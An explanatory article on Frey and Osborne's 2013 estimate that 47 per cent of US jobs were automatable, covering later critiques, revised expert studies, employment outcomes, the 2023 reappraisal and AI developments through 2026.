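Osborne himself adopted tasks as the unit of analysis in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence* (Duckworth, Graham and Osborne, 2019). He and his colleagues wrote that technology automates tasks or groups of tasks, not entire occupations, and cited the Frey and Osborne study as one of several that used frameworks too broad to reflect this. Osborne thus accepted a central premise of the 2016 critique by Arntz and colleagues, but he and his colleagues criticised its method for deriving task estimates from scores for whole occupations and for using the characteristics of workers.

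Duckworth and colleagues collected new judgements from 156 experts in machine learning, robotics and related fields. Each expert rated how far existing technology could automate the five most important tasks of each of five occupations, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (completely). This produced 4,599 ratings covering a new set of 70 occupations, chosen to represent the range of jobs. The researchers combined the ratings using a statistical method that gives more weight to experts who tend to agree with the others. Unlike in the 2013 exercise, experts could rate work as partly automatable, and the researchers documented how many people answered.

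Duckworth and colleagues grouped similar tasks from different occupations into work activities, such as routing mail, and trained a Gaussian process to score how automatable each of the 2,067 activities in O\*NET was. Sewing clothes scored 4.00 and teaching humanities at college 1.06. After weighting by employment, they found eight times as much work between "mostly" and "completely" automatable as between "mostly not" and "not at all". Production, office and sales occupations scored high, much as they had in 2013. The study does not give a figure to replace the 47 per cent, because Duckworth and colleagues did not calculate a share of jobs at high risk.

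The model's predictions were also only modestly accurate. They fell within half a point of the experts' combined rating 64.5 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for guessing the average rating for every activity. For instance, the model gave a low score to processing customer bills, which companies had already automated.

One likely reason is that O\*NET measures skills and abilities for occupations, not for individual tasks. Duckworth and colleagues therefore gave every task the skill profile of its whole occupation. A lawyer's courtroom argument and reading of statutes start with the same profile, even though one might be much harder for a machine. They also treated everyone in an occupation as having the same tasks, so their study cannot show how much workers with the same job title differ.

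The OECD later collected new expert judgements too. In *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, Lassebie and Quintini (2022) asked AI researchers to rate how automatable about 100 skills and abilities were, then linked the ratings to occupations. Even in the occupations at highest risk, only 18 to 27 per cent of the required skills and abilities were highly automatable. These percentages describe parts of jobs, so they cannot be compared directly with the earlier 14 per cent. The experts also answered before large language models came into wide use.

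## Technical feasibility and actual job loss

The estimates of 47, 9 and 14 per cent all count jobs that machines could do, but many readers took 47 per cent as the share of jobs Americans would lose. The Orchid Project, a research project, said on its website that computers were "highly likely" to take over these jobs in the next decade or two. *Oops*, a 2022 article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, said Frey and Osborne had estimated that technology would probably eliminate 47 per cent of jobs over 20 years.

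### Why a job at risk may survive

Arntz and colleagues gave three reasons why high automatability need not lead to job losses: firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and technology creates new jobs. They acknowledged that Frey and Osborne had repeatedly limited their claims to what machines could do.

They cited a 2015 survey of German firms by ZEW, their own institute, as evidence of slow adoption. Only 18 per cent of the firms knew of "Industrie 4.0", a government project to digitise manufacturing, and 4 per cent had started such a project or were about to. Firms may lack staff who can run the new machines, or find that workers still cost less. If many people lost their jobs, wages would fall, and keeping workers would become even cheaper. Laws can also delay adoption, for instance while legislators settle who is liable when a driverless car crashes. Some people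 will also pay extra for a human to do the work, particularly in nursing and care of the elderly.

Frey and Osborne had listed several of these obstacles in 2013. They pointed out that cotton producers mechanised first in eighteenth-century Britain because wages there were high relative to the price of machinery, and that California and Nevada were still changing their laws to allow driverless cars. But they expected cost to matter less in the long run, because wages would rise relative to the price of capital. Arntz and colleagues were describing what happens to wages when workers lose their jobs, so both accounts could be right, but over different periods.

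Workers can also change what they do. Arntz and colleagues cited research on earlier computerisation which found that workers adjusted mostly within their occupations, spending less time on routine tasks and more on work that complemented the computer. This argument does not apply easily to the 2013 estimate, because a label of 1 implied that machines could do every task in a job, which would leave the worker nothing to switch to unless the employer added new tasks. Arntz and colleagues also warned that new tasks may be too demanding for less qualified workers, whose jobs are the most automatable.

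New jobs can come from building the technology, from the extra sales firms make when their costs and prices fall, and from the spending of workers whose incomes rise. Arntz and colleagues cited an estimate that computerisation created 11.6 million jobs on net across 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. This is good evidence that automation need not reduce total employment, but weaker evidence about machine learning, because computers in that period mainly replaced routine work. Even when total employment rises, some workers can still be left without a job.

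Frey and Osborne themselves expected low-skilled workers to move into tasks that require creative and social intelligence, provided they could acquire the skills.

### Was it a prediction?

In their 2018 reply, Osborne and Frey wrote that the study was not a prediction, gave no timeline and "said nothing about the pace" of automation. They also wrote that they had not meant to suggest an "employment apocalypse". The 2013 paper supports them on the number of jobs lost, since they twice said in it that they were not estimating this.

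The reply is wrong about timing. As well as writing "perhaps a decade or two", Frey and Osborne said in 2013 that readers could treat the probability axis as "a rough timeline", with high-probability occupations "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They also wrote that wages and capital prices would affect "the timeline of our predictions". Osborne repeated the idea of an eventual "technological plateau" in Business Insider's *Here's The Percentage Odds That Your Job Gets Replaced By A Robot*.

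Frey and Osborne added this timeline themselves, and nothing in their calculation supports it. A score of 0.95 rather than 0.75 means that the model gives a higher probability that a job is automatable, not that machines will take over that job sooner.

According to the University of Oxford case study, Frey and Osborne worked with the BBC to develop its 2015 online tool, *Will a robot take your job?* Users enter a job title to find the likelihood that it "could be automated within the next two decades". The BBC kept the word "could", but turned Frey and Osborne's scores, which had no time limit, into probabilities over 20 years.

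Osborne and Frey's historical comparison in their 2018 reply doesn't settle how technical feasibility relates to job loss. They noted that agriculture employed over 40 per cent of the American workforce in 1900 and less than 2 per cent by 2018, and suggested that someone assessing automatability in 1900 would probably have arrived at a figure like theirs. The example shows that an economy can lose most of the jobs in a very large sector and still employ people elsewhere. But the decline took most of a century, and the figures measure actual employment, which Osborne and Frey said they were not trying to estimate.

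Frey himself used the disputed word "prediction" in a New Statesman interview seven years after the paper came out. Asked about lower estimates from the OECD and the consultancy McKinsey, he called his and Osborne's estimate "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". In the same interview he distinguished jobs at higher risk of automation from jobs that firms will automate, which also depends on businesses' appetite for automation and on social and political factors. He seems to have meant a prediction of exposure, so the remark contradicts the 2018 reply less directly than it appears to when quoted alone.

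### What happened to employment

Coelli and Borland tested whether US occupations with higher 2013 probabilities of automation had grown more slowly between 2013 and 2018. Employment growth should have been slower in those occupations if technology was an important influence on employment and the probabilities correctly measured exposure to it. Coelli and Borland did not expect the probabilities to match job losses exactly.

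Employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent in the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.148, where p is the probability of finding a difference at least as large if there were none). Using the full range of automation probabilities, rather than two groups, gave a clearer result. The table shows how much more slowly employment grew in an occupation with an automation probability of 1 than in one with a probability of 0, according to three of the regressions.

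| What Coelli and Borland included | Slower growth, in percentage points | p |
|---|---|---|
| Automation probability alone | 6.6 | 0.006 |
| Probability and four categories of work (routine or non-routine, cognitive or manual) | 2.7 | 0.345 |
| Probability and an index of how routine the work is | 1.6 | 0.704 |

On their own, Frey and Osborne's probabilities did predict slower employment growth, but they added little once Coelli and Borland separated routine from non-routine work, because the two measures overlap heavily. The high-risk group includes 81 per cent of employment in routine cognitive work (mostly office and sales jobs) but only 12 per cent in non-routine cognitive work. Employment in routine cognitive occupations grew by about 1 per cent over the five years, compared with 11 or 12 per cent in the other three categories. Coelli and Borland reached the same conclusion when they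 started the comparison in 2010 instead of 2013.

This counts against Frey and Osborne's claim that existing frameworks were inadequate for the new technologies. But the test was very unlikely to support that claim even if it was true, because firms had barely begun to use these technologies in 2013. Most of the automation between 2013 and 2018 probably involved older computer systems, which replace routine work, so a measure of routine work should do well in that period. The result is also imprecise. With the four categories included, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8 points slower growth to 3 points faster, so the probabilities may have contained useful information that the test could not detect.

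Employment also depends on demand. Frey and Osborne rated personal care aides as high risk, yet their number rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2018. The rating could have been wrong, or demand for care could have grown faster than automation. Five years of employment data can show that the scores were a poor guide to which occupations would shrink in that time, but we can find out whether machines could do the work only by testing them on it.

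ITIF treated the figure as a forecast of job loss and judged that it had failed. Its main evidence was that the US had added 16 million jobs since 2013 and that unemployment was only 3.7 per cent. Neither number tests the 2013 estimate, because an economy can automate many jobs while creating more. ITIF's comparison of individual occupations is more relevant. The number of insurance underwriters, whom Frey and Osborne had rated among the most automatable workers, rose by 16.4 per cent between 2013 and the end of 2021, while the number of recreational therapists, whom they had rated the safest, fell by 8.9 per cent.

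Across all occupations, ITIF found a correlation of 0.26 between higher risk scores and worse employment growth, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in employment growth between occupations. The relationship is weak, but it is in the direction one would expect from Frey and Osborne's scores, as it was in Coelli and Borland's simplest regressions.

### A forecast of employment

Osborne did help produce an employment forecast, without Frey. *The Future of Skills* (Bakhshi, Downing and colleagues, 2017) estimated which occupations would make up a larger or smaller share of the US and British workforces by 2030. Pearson, an education company, and Nesta, a British innovation foundation, published the study. Osborne and his colleagues complained that studies of automation, among which they cited Frey and Osborne's, had generally played down job creation and tended to ignore trends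 other than technology.

The researchers considered seven trends, including population ageing, globalisation, urbanisation and the growth of green industries. At workshops in Boston and London, experts discussed these trends, judged whether demand for particular occupations would grow, shrink or stay the same, and stated how confident they were. The first ten occupations were selected at random. An algorithm then chose 20 more from the areas where its predictions were least certain, whereas the 2013 group had preferred occupations it was sure about. The researchers used the experts' answers to train a model on 120 O\*NET features, rather than the nine used in 2013.

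About a fifth of workers were in occupations that the model rated likely to shrink, and a tenth were in occupations rated likely to grow. The other 70 per cent were in occupations whose future was too uncertain to predict. Bakhshi and colleagues attributed this uncertainty partly to the model's 120 features, which make occupations look less alike, so it is harder to apply a judgement about one to another.

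The 2013 estimate of 47 per cent covers jobs that machines could do. The 2017 estimate of 20 per cent is not a correction of it, because it concerns future demand from employers, allowing for factors such as ageing and trade. An occupation can be automatable and still grow. Frey and Osborne's model rated waiters highly automatable, for example, but Bakhshi and colleagues expected hospitality work to become more important because customers increasingly value distinctive products.

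The 20 per cent also refers to occupations shrinking as a share of the workforce. If the number of shop assistants rose by 5 per cent while total employment rose by 10 per cent, their share would fall even though more people did the job. The figure also leaves out the uncertain 70 per cent, some of whom may work in occupations that will decline. A headline such as Oxford Martin School's *New study forecasts only one in five workers in declining occupations* (2017) can give the impression that the other four have safe jobs.

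In that announcement, Osborne said the study showed what entirely new jobs might look like, including some accessible to people affected by automation. The 2013 estimate had left out new jobs, but Osborne did not say that its figure was wrong.

### The 2023 reappraisal

Frey and Osborne revisited their estimate in *Generative AI and the Future of Work: A Reappraisal*. According to the Oxford Martin School announcement, they found that generative AI had widened the scope of automation and would make many jobs easier for people with lower skills. They also expected firms to keep a human involved in most work, because the systems would continue to produce false information. Frey (2023), in *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, announced the paper under a headline that called widespread job displacement unlikely. The two had declined to make a forecast about actual jobs in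 2013. Neither makes the headline's forecast in the remarks quoted below it.

Osborne said that a key bottleneck in physical work is that "we can't accept mistakes", and that large neural networks make many mistakes nobody can explain. He expected firms to confine generative AI "for now" to lower-stakes activities, such as customer service or work in warehouses that engineers can redesign to suit the machines. This shifts the argument from whether a machine can do a task to whether anyone will trust it to, which is close to Arntz and colleagues' point about slow adoption.

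Frey said that language models could not readily replace in-person interaction, and that long-standing relationships would remain a human domain without major leaps in the technology. As a general rule, though, he thought AI could potentially automate tasks that people can do remotely. He expected the 2013 bottlenecks to persist for the foreseeable future "in the absence of major breakthroughs".

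Evidence from 2026 supports Frey's rule about remote work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of projects when researchers introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its model had reached 41.3 per cent.

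The creative bottleneck has weakened in at least one field, mathematics. In 2013 Frey and Osborne cited mathematicians as workers whose creative intelligence protects them from automation, and the 2023 announcements describe generative AI as better at recombining ideas than at making conceptual leaps. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1991, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Mathematics suits machines because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Frey and Osborne had based the creative bottleneck largely on the difficulty of specifying what people value, and this proof does not test that or Osborne's argument about physical work.

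According to the University of Oxford case study, Osborne told a House of Commons committee in 2016 that even creative jobs might eventually be at risk.

US employment has changed much less than AI's abilities. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 0.3 per cent of the 65 million jobs in Frey and Osborne's high-risk group. The count is only a rough guide to displacement, since it excludes people whom firms never hired, and companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

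The same Fortune article illustrates two of Arntz and colleagues' reasons. Only a quarter of US businesses used AI, and Goldman estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) suggests that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

The 2023 reappraisal is Osborne's latest known research response to the estimate. The Oxford Martin School's *Preparing societies for the future of work* (November 2026) repeats the disclaimer about job losses and dates, but in the School's words rather than Osborne's. In the University of Oxford's *Meeting the needs of society with AI*, a profile written around 2023, Osborne was less concerned about mass unemployment than about workers losing income, citing Uber, which reduced taxi drivers' incomes by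 about 10 per cent in the cities where it operated and made their work less stable.
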